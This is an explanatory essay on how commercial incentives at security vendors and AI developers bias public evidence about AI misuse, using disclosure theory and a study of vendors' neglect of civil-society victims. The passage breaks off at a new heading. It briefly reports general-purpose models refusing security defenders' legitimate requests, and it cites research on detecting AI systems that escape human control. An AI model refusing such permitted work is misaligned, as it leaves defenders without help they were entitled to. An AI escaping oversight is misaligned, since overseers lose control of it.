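# How commercial incentives shape the public evidence on AI misuse and security risk

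## Who produces public evidence on AI threats, and who pays for it

Public evidence on AI threats consists of the published reports, counts, surveys and incident records from which outsiders learn how criminals, spies and abusers use AI. These uses range from fraudulent emails and fake videos to break-ins in which a model does part of the work. Security vendors and AI developers supply most of this evidence. Security vendors sell products and services that defend against attacks, fraud or fakes. AI developers build and sell the models, and some now sell security products as well. Governments, universities, news outlets and non-profit groups also publish evidence, often relying on what the companies have released.

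Threat intelligence (information about attackers, their methods and their targets) grew into an industry during the 2010s, before AI threat reports appeared. Firms sell it to clients or publish it in free reports. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026), in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, gathered 12,723 such public reports from 1,626 publishers. Most of the publishers were commercial firms, though some were government agencies and specialist news sites, and the fifty most prolific produced 57.8% of the reports. The study's archives contain fewer reports from after 2022, so it describes the industry that AI threat reports joined more than the AI reports themselves.

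### From an attack to a headline

A criminal might use a commercial chatbot to write a convincing invoice email and a small program that steals passwords, then send both to the accounts department of a mid-sized company, where an employee opens the attachment. The public hears of the attack only after someone observes it, investigates it, classifies it as AI-related and publishes it, and others pass it on.

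If the company runs a security vendor's software, that software records the malicious program and sends the details to the vendor. Data that a firm collects automatically from its own products and customers is called telemetry. The vendor then has the program but not the conversation that produced it, while the AI developer has the conversation but no way of knowing whether the email arrived or whether anyone lost money. If the criminal had run an open model on a private computer, no developer would have a log, and if the company had bought no security product, no vendor would have telemetry. Software flaws are much easier to study from outside, because what happens to a flaw after its discovery leaves a public record, whereas a criminal's chat is recorded on the developer's servers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of an Anthropic programme that gave selected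 organisations early access to a powerful model, could therefore draw on outside data.

Someone must then decide that the case deserves an investigator's time. Guerrero-Saade (2016), then a researcher at the security vendor Kaspersky, wrote that an inquiry usually starts with a client's vague request for help after a suspected breach, or with a malware sample that arrives without context. Researchers do the technical work, but he reported that their firms' sales, marketing and public relations departments set the strategic priorities. He added that firms sometimes drop a sensitive investigation a customer asked for because a government body pressures them. This is one insider's account, and it is ten years old. AI developers usually have no client asking for an investigation, so their own staff choose which suspicious accounts to examine, and outsiders cannot examine the ones they pass over.

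Whoever investigates an attack also decides whether to call it "AI-enabled", and there is no common threshold for doing so. In the example, the model wrote an email that a competent scammer could have written unaided, so investigators could disagree about whether the label applies. The label can also obscure uplift, a more useful measure of how much more harm, or how much faster, an attacker can do with AI than without it. Guerrero-Saade made the same complaint about "advanced persistent threat", the industry's favourite term for state espionage, which firms applied to attacks that were not advanced or not persistent because it was convenient and easy to market.

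According to Guerrero-Saade, a firm shares its findings first with the client, then with other likely victims in the same sector, and last with the public, in a version that leaves out whatever would identify the client. The firm decides what to leave out. Outsiders most need the indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a server address or a file fingerprint, that let them check whether the same attacker reached them. Suarez-Roman and colleagues found such traces in 66.8% of the reports they examined, although some of the rest were policy or publicity documents in which nobody would expect any.

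Journalists then summarise the report, and compilers of incident lists add it to their records. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, relies heavily on media coverage and public submissions, so *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) warns that it is biased towards newsworthy cases. In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, the advisory firm Forrester encourages corporate security chiefs to take AI developers' disclosures to the board as "ammo" for a larger budget. A director who comes across the invoice attack in a newspaper, a database and a budget presentation may think three sources have confirmed it, when all three rely on the same observer.

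### The producers and their income

Security vendors depend on subscriptions to their products. SentinelOne, an American vendor whose software protects computers and cloud systems, took in $1,001 million in the year to January 2026, according to edgar.tools. It spent $525 million of that on sales and marketing and $324 million on research and development. Neither figure isolates the cost of investigating attackers. But SentinelOne says in its annual report that its marketing activities include identifying "threat research discoveries that illustrate the business outcomes and differentiation of our solution".

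Vendors also pay for evidence that other organisations publish. The annual *Cyberthreat Defense Report* surveys about 1,200 security decision-makers in 17 countries on the threats that worry them and the defences they plan to buy. Its publisher, CyberEdge (2026), describes itself as a marketing firm that helps security vendors succeed. In a promotion for new sponsors, CyberEdge priced packages from $8,000 to $20,000, with benefits that included a logo on the report, the raw survey data and a "courtesy review of report drafts". Firms with an interest in the findings can therefore read them before the public does, although none of this shows that a sponsor has ever altered one.

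AI developers earn their money by selling access to their models, and until recently an attack carried out with a model was simply bad for business. Now that some developers also sell security tools, such attacks can create demand for their products. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) announced a tool that scans a customer's code for flaws and drafts repairs. It opened with a warning that models will soon be particularly good at exploiting such flaws. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) likewise began with attackers using AI at "unprecedented speed and scale", then introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work and open only to approved users. There was demand for such a model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had found ordinary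 models refusing their legitimate requests. Seventeen days later, the technology site SiliconANGLE published Riley's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale* (2026). At least two of the firms behind that warning were selling protection against such attacks. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic had described Claude Security in a filing to the American securities regulator.

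Google had reached the same position in a different way, through its cloud business, which bought the security vendor Wiz and sells its own threat intelligence.

These products tie together companies that might otherwise check each other's claims. Anthropic names CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne and Wiz among the firms building its model into their tools. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) also lists CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners in the Daybreak programme. SentinelOne uses Google's threat intelligence in one of its services and lists Wiz, which Google owns, as a competitor. A vendor in this position can still dispute a developer's report, but it would be contradicting one of its suppliers.

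The remaining producers have other sources of funding. Taxpayers fund government agencies, which issue warnings and forecasts and are also large customers of the vendors. University researchers depend on grants, often from interested parties. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a paper on using AI to produce threat intelligence, lists the US Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security and IBM in its acknowledgements. Trade journalism depends partly on money from the companies it covers. The security publisher ISMG sells marketing programmes to vendors and promises them, in *Brand Awareness*, that readers' trust in its name is "passed along" to participants.

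Non-profit groups that help victims rely largely on foundation funding. The best known, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, investigates digital attacks on dissidents, journalists and activists. Another, Access Now, runs a helpline for such people. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay), a study of 700 threat reports, acknowledges support from funders including the Ford, MacArthur, Oak and Open Society foundations. It also notes that independent centres have only a fraction of the vendors' resources.

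### Why a threat report works as advertising

A company that suffers no break-in this year cannot tell whether its security product worked or whether nobody serious attacked it. Comparing products before buying one is about as hard. The best-known public test comes from MITRE, an American non-profit, which imitates the methods of real attackers in a laboratory network and records which steps each volunteer vendor's product detects. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) reports that participation fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. In 2024 some vendors tuned their products to the test, and those products raised so many alarms over harmless activity that they would have swamped a real security team. Two-thirds of that year's entrants still detected less than half of what they should have. By 2025 the weaker entrants had left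 and the average detection rate was close to 100%, so the results gave buyers almost no help in choosing between products.

Some strong vendors also withdrew from the MITRE evaluations. Microsoft, which had promoted its ranking, withdrew in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). The companies said they needed the staff and time for other work. SentinelOne's next annual report nevertheless cites the evaluations as independent validation of its products. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* adds that many practitioners struggle to interpret the results, partly because MITRE does not say which outcomes are better. Forrester analyst Allie Mellen, quoted in SecurityWeek, advises buyers to distrust any vendor that boasts of a 100% result.

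So buyers look for other signs of quality, such as an impressive investigation. According to Maschmeyer and colleagues, a vendor typically has three products: free public reports, fuller reports for subscribers, and protection services at a much higher price. The free reports advertise the other two. Guerrero-Saade calls the intended result a "PR-coup". Customers reason that staff who can take apart a spy agency's malware can also protect an ordinary business. That inference has some merit, since incompetent firms rarely produce good forensic work. But a small research team's skill is weak evidence about the software on a customer's laptops, and a dramatic case shows off that skill far better than a routine one.

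Forrester argues that distrust holds back corporate purchases of AI, and that AI developers' misuse reports counter it by showing that the developer detected the abuse, stopped it and added safeguards. A frightening report can also suggest that the developer's model is powerful. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an interview study on detecting AI systems that escape human control, records one practitioner's view that dramatic stories of AI behaviour may serve commercial and investor relations as much as they reflect operational reality. *Signals in the Noise* recommends treating AI companies as interested parties and checking their accounts against technical evidence from other sources.

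The public would not be better off without these reports. A free report is a public good because anyone can read it without leaving less for others. Markets tend to supply too few such goods, since the producer bears the whole cost while others get most of the benefit. Firms fund these reports anyway because they serve as advertising. Suarez-Roman and colleagues found that any two publishers typically overlap very little, both in the attackers they track and in what they disclose about the same attacker, so a report that one firm withholds may have no replacement. The public depends even more on companies for evidence of AI misuse because, as Forrester points out, only the model providers can see how attackers use their systems. The usual remedy for a public good is for the state to provide it, but Maschmeyer and colleagues doubt that this would work for activists and dissidents, whose main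 attackers are state security agencies.

### Four incentives, and who else has them

A commercial interest can distort evidence in at least four ways, each of which leaves different signs, so the objection that a source is selling something is too general to be of much use.

1. *To exaggerate.* Fear sells protection. Threat inflation means presenting a threat as larger, newer or more certain than the evidence supports. It often works through a missing denominator, the total from which a count is drawn: "attacks doubled" may mean that the vendor doubled its customers. Outsiders can sometimes catch this by checking the claim against the data.
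2. *To report only what is new.* A researcher at a prominent vendor told Maschmeyer and colleagues that a case needs "something unique" to make it into a public report. Forrester makes a related complaint, that the field dwells on novel attacks although successful breaches rarely need them. The invoice email in the example above would probably never appear, however many companies it robbed.
3. *To ignore victims who cannot pay.* A report on an attack against a bank speaks to other banks. A report on an attack against a women's shelter reaches few potential customers. The result is selection bias, an error that arises because the cases observed or published differ systematically from the rest. Every single report can be accurate and the collection still misleading.
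4. *To stay silent about one's own failures.* Forrester says security vendors reveal their own breaches only when someone forces them to. Here the pull is towards understatement, so a reader who discounts every company claim as hype will get these cases exactly wrong.

An AI developer has reasons both to publicize and to play down criminal misuse of its model. Reporting the misuse makes the model look powerful and the developer look vigilant, but it may also alarm customers and regulators. These motives alone do not show whether a given report overstates or understates the threat, so readers have to judge that from the evidence.

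Other producers of public evidence also have incentives that can skew it. Agencies that warn of a threat may gain money and powers to counter it, and governments that spy have reasons to keep their own operations out of public reports. Academics need publishable results, which favours striking findings over routine ones, and many depend on vendors' data. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that independent research centres have their own selection bias, towards threats to civil society; one of the three, Ronald Deibert, directs one such centre, the Citizen Lab. Little evidence is independent in the strict sense that its producer neither gains from a particular finding nor needs the consent of a party that does.

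Sceptics of AI threats can have commercial interests too. In Tech Monitor, David Sancho, a senior threat researcher at the security vendor Trend Micro, disputed two prominent reports of AI-driven attacks and argued that AI mostly helps criminals refine what they already do. A firm with established products benefits from the view that the threat is still familiar. But readers can check his objections, including his claim that one of the reports contained no technical indicators, regardless of who employs him.

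## How accurate reports can still mislead

The public can be badly wrong about how common a threat is even if every report it receives is true. This happens when the people who choose which cases to publish favor one kind over another. The size of the error can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### The publication-odds rule

Suppose a security vendor sees 1,000 intrusions in a year, 50 of them using AI. Its researchers write up 15 of the 50 and 5 of the other 950, and every report is accurate. Readers see 20 reports, 15 of them about AI, and infer that attackers use AI in 75% of intrusions, when the true share is 5%.

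The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the number of AI cases divided by the number of other cases:

published odds = true odds × (publication rate of AI cases ÷ publication rate of other cases)

The true odds here are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The vendor published 30% of its AI cases and about 0.53% of the rest, so an AI case was 57 times as likely to be published. Multiplying 1/19 by 57 gives odds of 3 to 1, so 75% of the published cases are AI cases. The rule has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence, when the theorem is written in odds, as in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

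The bias depends only on the ratio between the rates at which the vendor publishes AI cases and other cases. If it published twice as many of both, 75% of its reports would still be about AI cases, and the extra reports would make readers more confident in that figure. A reader who knew the ratio could divide the number of AI reports by it and recover the true share, but calculating the ratio requires the unpublished cases. Fifteen AI reports out of 20 are consistent with a true share of 75% if the vendor is equally likely to publish either kind, 50% if it is three times as likely to publish an AI case, 23% if ten times and 5% if 57 times.

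A ratio of 57 can build up over several stages without a very strong preference at any of them. A case has to pass through detection, investigation, labelling and publication, and the ratios at each stage multiply. If AI cases are 2.75 times as likely as other cases to pass each of the four stages, they are about 57 times as likely to be published. A change in the ratio can also create a trend in published cases when attackers' behaviour has not changed. If the vendor favoured AI cases threefold last year and 57-fold this year, the AI share of published cases would rise from 14% to 75%.

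The ratio can also fall below one, as it would for break-ins that a company finds embarrassing, and then the published share is too low. The rule applies to shares and trends, including those that readers draw from AI developers' counts of banned accounts, but not to whether the cases happened. Fifteen accurate reports show that at least fifteen such intrusions happened, however the vendor picked them. For a wholly new kind of attack, the fact that it has happened may be more important than its share or trend.

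### Why suspicious readers cannot force everything out

A well-known economic argument holds that selective reporting should be self-defeating. Milgrom and Grossman each published a version of it in 1981, Grossman's in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Grossman's example is a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller announces "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller announces nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Any seller with apples, even a monopolist whom the buyer will never meet again, therefore does best to give the true number.

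By this argument, readers who knew that the vendor above had handled 1,000 intrusions would assume that none of the 980 unpublished ones involved AI, and would put the share involving AI at 1.5%. A vendor whose only motive was to exaggerate the threat would then have to publish its other 35 AI cases, which would bring the share to the correct figure of 5%.

The argument depends on several premises, and threat reports meet few of them.

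1. *The seller cannot lie, and buyers can check every statement for free.* Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is cheap to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. Threat reports contain statements of both kinds. Outsiders can often check a server address, but whether the attacker used a chatbot may depend on logs that only the developer holds.
2. *Disclosure costs the seller nothing.* Writing up an intrusion takes skilled staff, and publishing it may expose a client or warn the attacker.
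3. *Buyers know which way the seller wants to push them.* Apple sellers always want the box to seem fuller. An AI developer may want misuse of its model to look serious or trivial, so readers cannot tell which assumption is the pessimistic one.
4. *Buyers know what the seller knows.* Grossman's buyers know the size of the box and know that the seller has counted. Readers of a threat report rarely know how many intrusions the firm saw, or whether anyone looked for AI in them.
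5. *Buyers draw the suspicious conclusion.* They have to treat silence as bad news every time.

The failure of the fourth premise matters most. Milgrom concedes that the model is extreme, since the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests letting how much the seller knows vary in a way that buyers cannot check, but does not explore that case. A few years later, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) took up the related puzzle of why company managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price.

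The apple box shows what happens when silence may be innocent. Suppose half of all sellers have never counted their apples and cannot prove it, and buyers think every number from zero to 100 is equally likely. A silent seller may be hiding a poor box or may not know the count, and buyers who allow for both will value the box at about 41 apples. Sellers who know they have fewer than 41 will therefore stay silent, and those who know they have more will say so. The poorest boxes then sell for more than they are worth, even though the buyers have made no mistake. A security vendor has many more innocent reasons for silence than an apple seller, such as client confidentiality, a police inquiry or a shortage of analysts.

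Limited attention also leads to selection. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few facts, and the seller presents the most favourable ones. This does no harm as long as the buyer knows how many facts the seller had to choose from and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Readers of a report with ten case studies could reason the same way, but they can't tell from the cases alone whether the ten were chosen from twelve or from ten thousand.

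Real readers are less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of threat reports get almost no such feedback, since they rarely learn what the firm left out.

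### Two models of industry influence

Philosophers of science have studied how the selective use of true evidence affects readers who take it at face value. They started with the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted independent research that suited it and also funded research of its own, publishing only the convenient results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates both practices on a computer.

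In the simulation, scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time and treatment B slightly more often, but the scientists know only that B is either a little better or a little worse than A. In each round, those who favour B run a fixed number of trials of it, share the results with their contacts and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. A group of policy makers starts out leaning towards A. They run no trials, and each listens to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and, without altering any, forwards to all the policy makers only those in which B did badly.

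Under a wide range of settings, the scientists become almost certain that B is better while the policy makers become almost certain that it is worse. Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war between the scientists and the propagandist. On average, each round multiplies a policy maker's belief in B by two factors, one above 1 from the scientists and one below 1 from the propagandist. If their product is below 1, further evidence makes the policy makers more wrong.

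The propagandist depends on results that point the wrong way by chance, which are common in small experiments. If B works 55% of the time, it will succeed in fewer than half the trials in about 26% of ten-trial experiments. Twenty scientists testing it would produce about five such results a round. With 1,000 trials per experiment, fewer than one experiment in a thousand would mislead. When the simulated propagandist runs its own experiments and publishes selectively, its best strategy is also to make them as small as possible. A thousand single-trial studies would yield about 450 failures to publicise, whereas one study of a thousand trials would almost certainly yield nothing it could use. A threat report on one intrusion resembles a single-trial study. However careful the forensic work, a publisher with many such cases can select from them to create almost any impression.

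Accurate reports can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, the policy makers approached the truth more slowly than if they had seen every result. A journalist who reported only surprising results sometimes led them to the wrong conclusion, though this depended heavily on the size of the experiments. Repetition can also mislead. In the main version of the model, a policy maker can hear the same result from a scientist and from the propagandist and count it twice, as readers may when several outlets repeat one firm's report. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but didn't change the overall pattern.

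The propagandist loses when the difference between the treatments is large, when experiments are big, or when policy makers listen to many scientists directly. The simulated policy makers never account for someone having filtered their evidence, and Weatherall and colleagues leave modeling policy makers who do to future work. They claim only that the process is realistic enough to occur, and rely on historical research to show that it did with tobacco. Their model may be too optimistic for AI threats, because its policy makers can always turn to a community of independent scientists who see the underlying facts. Hardly any such community exists for criminal use of commercial chatbots.

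Selection can also begin before anyone has a result to share. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) opens with a case from cardiology. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A cautious group at Harvard measured whether patients lived longer. Others measured only whether the irregular beats stopped, which took days or weeks instead of years and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the second group, whose members published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on regulators' panels until their method became standard. One of the researchers, Roger Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, and the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial eventually showed that the drugs raised the risk of death, and estimates of the deaths they caused range from tens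 of thousands to hundreds of thousands. The researchers the companies favoured had held their views before they were funded, and many of them helped run the trial that exposed the danger.

Holman and Bruner ruled out unconscious corruption by simulating 20 researchers whose beliefs and choices did not respond to funding. Giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time and withholding it succeeds 50% of the time, but each researcher's method of measurement shifts those figures up or down. Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of an existing member, most often a productive one. Industry pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a few percentage points. That funding alone makes the community much less likely to conclude that withholding the drug is better, and more funding lowers the chance further.

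An independent funder does not necessarily help. When a public agency in the simulation funded the most productive researchers, its money went disproportionately to those industry had already made productive, and the community did worse. The community did considerably better when the agency ignored industry-funded work when judging productivity.

The effect disappears if all the researchers use the same method. In this model, disagreement about methods does harm even without industry money, and funding makes it worse. The result also depends on the assumption that newcomers copy productive colleagues, which is plausible for medicine but which nobody has measured for security research. Security researchers certainly disagree about methods. One may count every attack in which a criminal consulted a chatbot, while another counts only attacks that would have failed without one. A vendor that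 gave its data or sponsorship to the first researcher would get higher numbers from someone who already sincerely preferred the broad definition.

### What survives a discount for interest

Readers should not ignore what a company publishes about a threat just because it profits from that threat, but the company's interest does affect how much they should trust its word alone. Treating a claim as false because of who made it is a mistake known as the genetic fallacy. Holman and Bruner describe a long-running dispute over how to treat industry-funded research. Some scholars would give it less weight, while others object that facts do not depend on who states them, and one group of industry scientists called the distrust "completely irrational".

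Bayes' theorem shows how much a vendor's incentive to report attacks weakens its reports as evidence. Suppose an investigator with nothing to gain would report an AI-run attack with 90% probability if it had happened and 1% if it had not. The investigator's report multiplies the odds that the attack happened by 90. A vendor eager for such a story might report it with 90% probability if it had happened and 30% if it had not, so its report multiplies the odds by only 3. A reader who initially thought the attack 20% likely should move to 96% after the investigator's report, but only to 43% after the vendor's. The vendor's report is much weaker evidence, but it still supports the claim. It would count against the claim only if the vendor were more likely to report the attack when it had not happened than when it had.

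In practice nobody knows these percentages, and people discount badly. In the National Academies' workshop record, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the researcher Sah reported that people either ignore a declared conflict of interest or discount the advice erratically, because they don't know how far the conflict has biased it. Some physicians became less willing to prescribe a drug after learning who had funded the trial, however rigorous the trial was. Medicine also has no standard discount we could use. According to a blog post published by PLOS, the review people usually cite on sponsorship bias dates from 2017 and does not define sponsorship precisely.

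Readers can avoid much of this guesswork by relying on evidence that would be hard to produce if the claim were false. Indicators of compromise, such as malicious files, are the clearest example. Once other organisations find the same file on their own networks, the commercial interests of the firm that first described it hardly matter. But the file confirms only that the attack took place. It seldom shows whether a model wrote the code, so readers may still have only the firm's word that AI was involved.

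Readers can also usually believe a report that goes against the reporting company's own interest. A vendor, for example, has little reason to invent a break-in through its own product. But it is hard to tell which reports are against a company's interest, because an AI developer can also gain from reporting misuse of its model.

Claims about what a model can do can often be checked with a repeatable test. If outsiders can run the test themselves, they don't have to rely on the company's account of the result. They should also add their own tasks, since the company may have tried many tests and published the most impressive.

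None of these checks would correct the 75% in the vendor example, because every report was true. To correct that figure, readers would need to know that the vendor saw 1,000 intrusions and how it decided which of them involved AI.

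## Commercial threat reports and the civil society targets they left out

Outsiders can rarely calculate directly how likely a vendor is to publish what it finds, but they can compare vendors' reports on an attacker with what other investigators find about the same attacker. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, does this for attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists, charities and other groups outside government and business. It uses 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, of which security vendors wrote 629 and independent research centres wrote 71. The period ended before criminals had useful chatbots, but many of the same vendors now report on AI threats.

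### The Citizen Lab as a second observer

The comparison relies heavily on the Citizen Lab, Deibert's own centre. In 2009 its researchers found that a hacking operation against the Tibetan government in exile was part of a Chinese espionage campaign that had reached government agencies and civil society groups in 103 countries. The report showed that outsiders could gather evidence on state hacking, and vendors soon began publishing similar investigations. According to Maschmeyer and colleagues, the vendors copied the method but wrote about different victims. In *Eliminating a Blind Spot*, Maschmeyer (2018) gives the example of Aurora, a 2009 campaign that became famous because the attackers broke into more than thirty large companies and stole Google's source code. Few people heard that its other main target was the Tibetan community.

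The Citizen Lab has no customers to protect, and it finds cases by investigating a type of abuse. In October 2018, while studying human rights violations linked to the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, it reported that an operator associated with the Saudi government had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who posted satirical videos. Abdulaziz had been planning an opposition campaign over WhatsApp with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents murdered in Istanbul the day after the report came out. Nobody has established whether the surveillance led to the murder.

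### What gets a case into a public report

Maschmeyer and colleagues drew on public statements, earlier research and one formal interview with a vendor's researcher to identify three things that make a vendor more likely to publish a case:

- *A novel technique.* An example is a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has issued a fix.
- *A prominent victim.* Prominence here means revenue potential, so governments, armed forces and large companies rank highest. Most vendors have their headquarters in the Global North, where victims should therefore get more coverage.
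- *A prominent attacker.* This could be a rival of the country where the vendor's customers live, a group already in the news, or one with an earlier attack that people saw as a national threat.

Attacks on civil society usually lack a new technique or a prominent victim. Activists tend to have weak defences, so simple, familiar methods often work against them, and they can rarely afford a vendor's premium services.

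The researchers derived three hypotheses from these criteria: vendors would under-report threats to civil society, focus more on the Global North, and mostly attribute attacks to the main adversaries of the United States (Russia, China, Iran and North Korea). They then coded each report for how much it focused on civil society (as the main focus, a secondary focus or a passing mention), where the victims were, and which state the publisher held responsible. Vendors named a particular state with reasonable confidence in about half of their reports.

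### What the 700 reports contained

Threats to civil society came up in 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%). They were the main focus of 22 (4%) and received limited analysis in 30 and a passing mention in the other 30.

These figures are hard to interpret on their own because nobody knows what share of all targeted attacks hit civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues had decided in advance that a small proportion would confirm their hypothesis and a majority would refute it, but if the true share were 13%, the vendors' reports would have matched it exactly.

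The figures on commercial spyware are more informative because they can be compared with the Citizen Lab's findings. Only eight commercial reports tracked the use of such spyware against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. The Citizen Lab detected spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018, and tracked its use against civil society in 22 of them.

The vendors' coverage also had wide geographical gaps. Their reports on civil society victims concerned China most often, 25 times, but recorded only three operations in Africa and South America combined, all in Egypt. The independent centres published about a ninth as many reports, yet they documented twelve cases in five African countries and six more in Mexico, Ecuador, Brazil and Paraguay. Access Now's helpline also received requests from a much wider range of countries than the vendors' reports covered.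 This evidence shows that there were cases in places where the far better funded vendors reported almost none. It does not show the true distribution of attacks, because independent centres look for victims of this kind and people call a helpline only if they have heard of it.

When vendors attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases (88%). Independent centres named one of those three in 6 of 17 cases. They attributed the other 11 to Ethiopia and Mexico (three each) and Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain (one each). Vendors attributed no attacks on civil society to any of these seven governments. China, Russia and Iran run some of the world's largest hacking operations, so a high share for them is plausible, as the study acknowledges. Some of the other governments, including Saudi Arabia, used commercial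 spyware, so the gaps in attribution and spyware coverage may partly overlap.

### APT28, the same attacker seen by different observers

The study's best evidence concerns APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. Because the reports being compared all cover the same attacker, the differences between them can't come from observers having studied different groups.

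Vendors found APT28 very interesting. It appears in 57 of their reports, 9% of the total, although they were tracking more than forty groups. Of those 57 reports, 15 mentioned threats to civil society and 2 gave them priority. The other 42 left them out. (The study prints 39 here, but the percentage beside it, 74%, fits 42.)

Yet civil society was one of the group's main targets. The vendor SecureWorks analysed an APT28 phishing campaign from 2016 and found that 41% of the targets were military and 36% were activists, journalists or non-governmental organisations. The Citizen Lab investigated a similar campaign in which 24% of the targets were governments and 21% were civil society. Its victims included David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Kremlin. The attackers stole his emails, inserted false material and leaked the result.

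The publication-odds rule gives a rough estimate of the bias, which depends on what counts as coverage. If SecureWorks' 36% is civil society's true share of targets, other targets were about 15 times as likely as civil society to be a report's priority. With the Citizen Lab's 21%, the ratio is about 7. If a passing mention counts as coverage, the ratio is only 1.6 with SecureWorks' figure, and the bias disappears with the Citizen Lab's, because 26% of the reports mentioned civil society. That last result understates the bias because a single report often lists many kinds of victim. If a fifth of a group's phishing targets activists and journalists, far more than a fifth of the reports about it should mention them. None of these ratios is precise, because the SecureWorks and Citizen Lab percentages count the targets of particular phishing campaigns, and APT28 also broke into networks by other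 means.

Individual firms' reports are perhaps more persuasive. FireEye's first report on APT28, in 2014, highlighted the group's targeting of journalists. FireEye's survey of the group's activity from 2014 to 2017 named one civil society target, the dissident band Pussy Riot, which was already famous. SecureWorks published its first report on the phishing campaign one day after another vendor, CrowdStrike, revealed APT28's breach of the Democratic National Committee.

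Maschmeyer and colleagues also examined two campaigns against Tibetan activists. One was a phishing operation that the Citizen Lab estimated had cost about $1,000. No vendor reported it, before or after the Citizen Lab did. Six months later, the vendor Recorded Future published a thorough report on a new campaign against Tibetans by the same attacker, whose methods had become more sophisticated.

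Tropic Trooper, a group that also attacked governments and companies in Asia, ran the other campaign. Five commercial reports covered the group, and none mentioned civil society. One of them, by the accounting firm PwC, quoted earlier Citizen Lab research on the group. Another, by Trend Micro, listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among its indicators of compromise but did not discuss what it implied. Both firms had evidence of civil society targets and left it out of their accounts of the victims, though it is not clear why. An analyst may have overlooked one address in a long technical list, and a firm that wants something new to report has little reason to repeat what the Citizen Lab has already published.

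### Other explanations for the gap

Maschmeyer and colleagues describe their statistics as a "hoop test". If the theory had failed, they would have had to drop it, but passing does not rule out competing explanations. They also admit that their case studies provide no "smoking gun".

The strongest alternative to the commercial explanation is that vendors do not see attacks on civil society. A Tibetan charity, for example, is seldom a customer, so attacks on it rarely appear in a vendor's telemetry. In guidance for civil society groups, CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies from five other countries wrote that missing telemetry makes it harder for both companies and governments to measure the threat accurately. Even large vendors see only part of what any one attacker does. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites research by Bouwman and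 colleagues, who compared the indicators that two leading vendors sold on 22 hacking groups and found almost no overlap.

Limited visibility could explain why commercial reports left out the $1,000 phishing campaign and much of the spyware, since a product that protects office computers records nothing from a dissident's phone. It cannot explain the omissions in the APT28 case, where vendors' own data showed the civil society targets, or the address in Trend Micro's list. Vendors probably failed to see some targets and chose not to report others. Both problems are commercial in origin, because market demand determines whose computers a vendor monitors and which cases make good publicity. A vendor that omits what it knows could publish more, but one that sees nothing would first need access to the victims' devices. AI developers monitor the attacker's account, so they can report the surveillance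 of dissidents even if none of those dissidents are customers.

A more charitable explanation is that threat researchers, like academics, write up what is technically interesting. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that this is possible and expect it to produce much the same gap. A simple phishing email is of little interest to either engineers or marketing departments. So the study gives stronger evidence that the gap exists than that the profit motive alone caused it.

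Harm to activists is also harder to measure than a company's losses. As Maschmeyer points out, spying on activists more often leads to arrests, persecution of relatives and a slow loss of trust within a community.

### How later research inherits the selection

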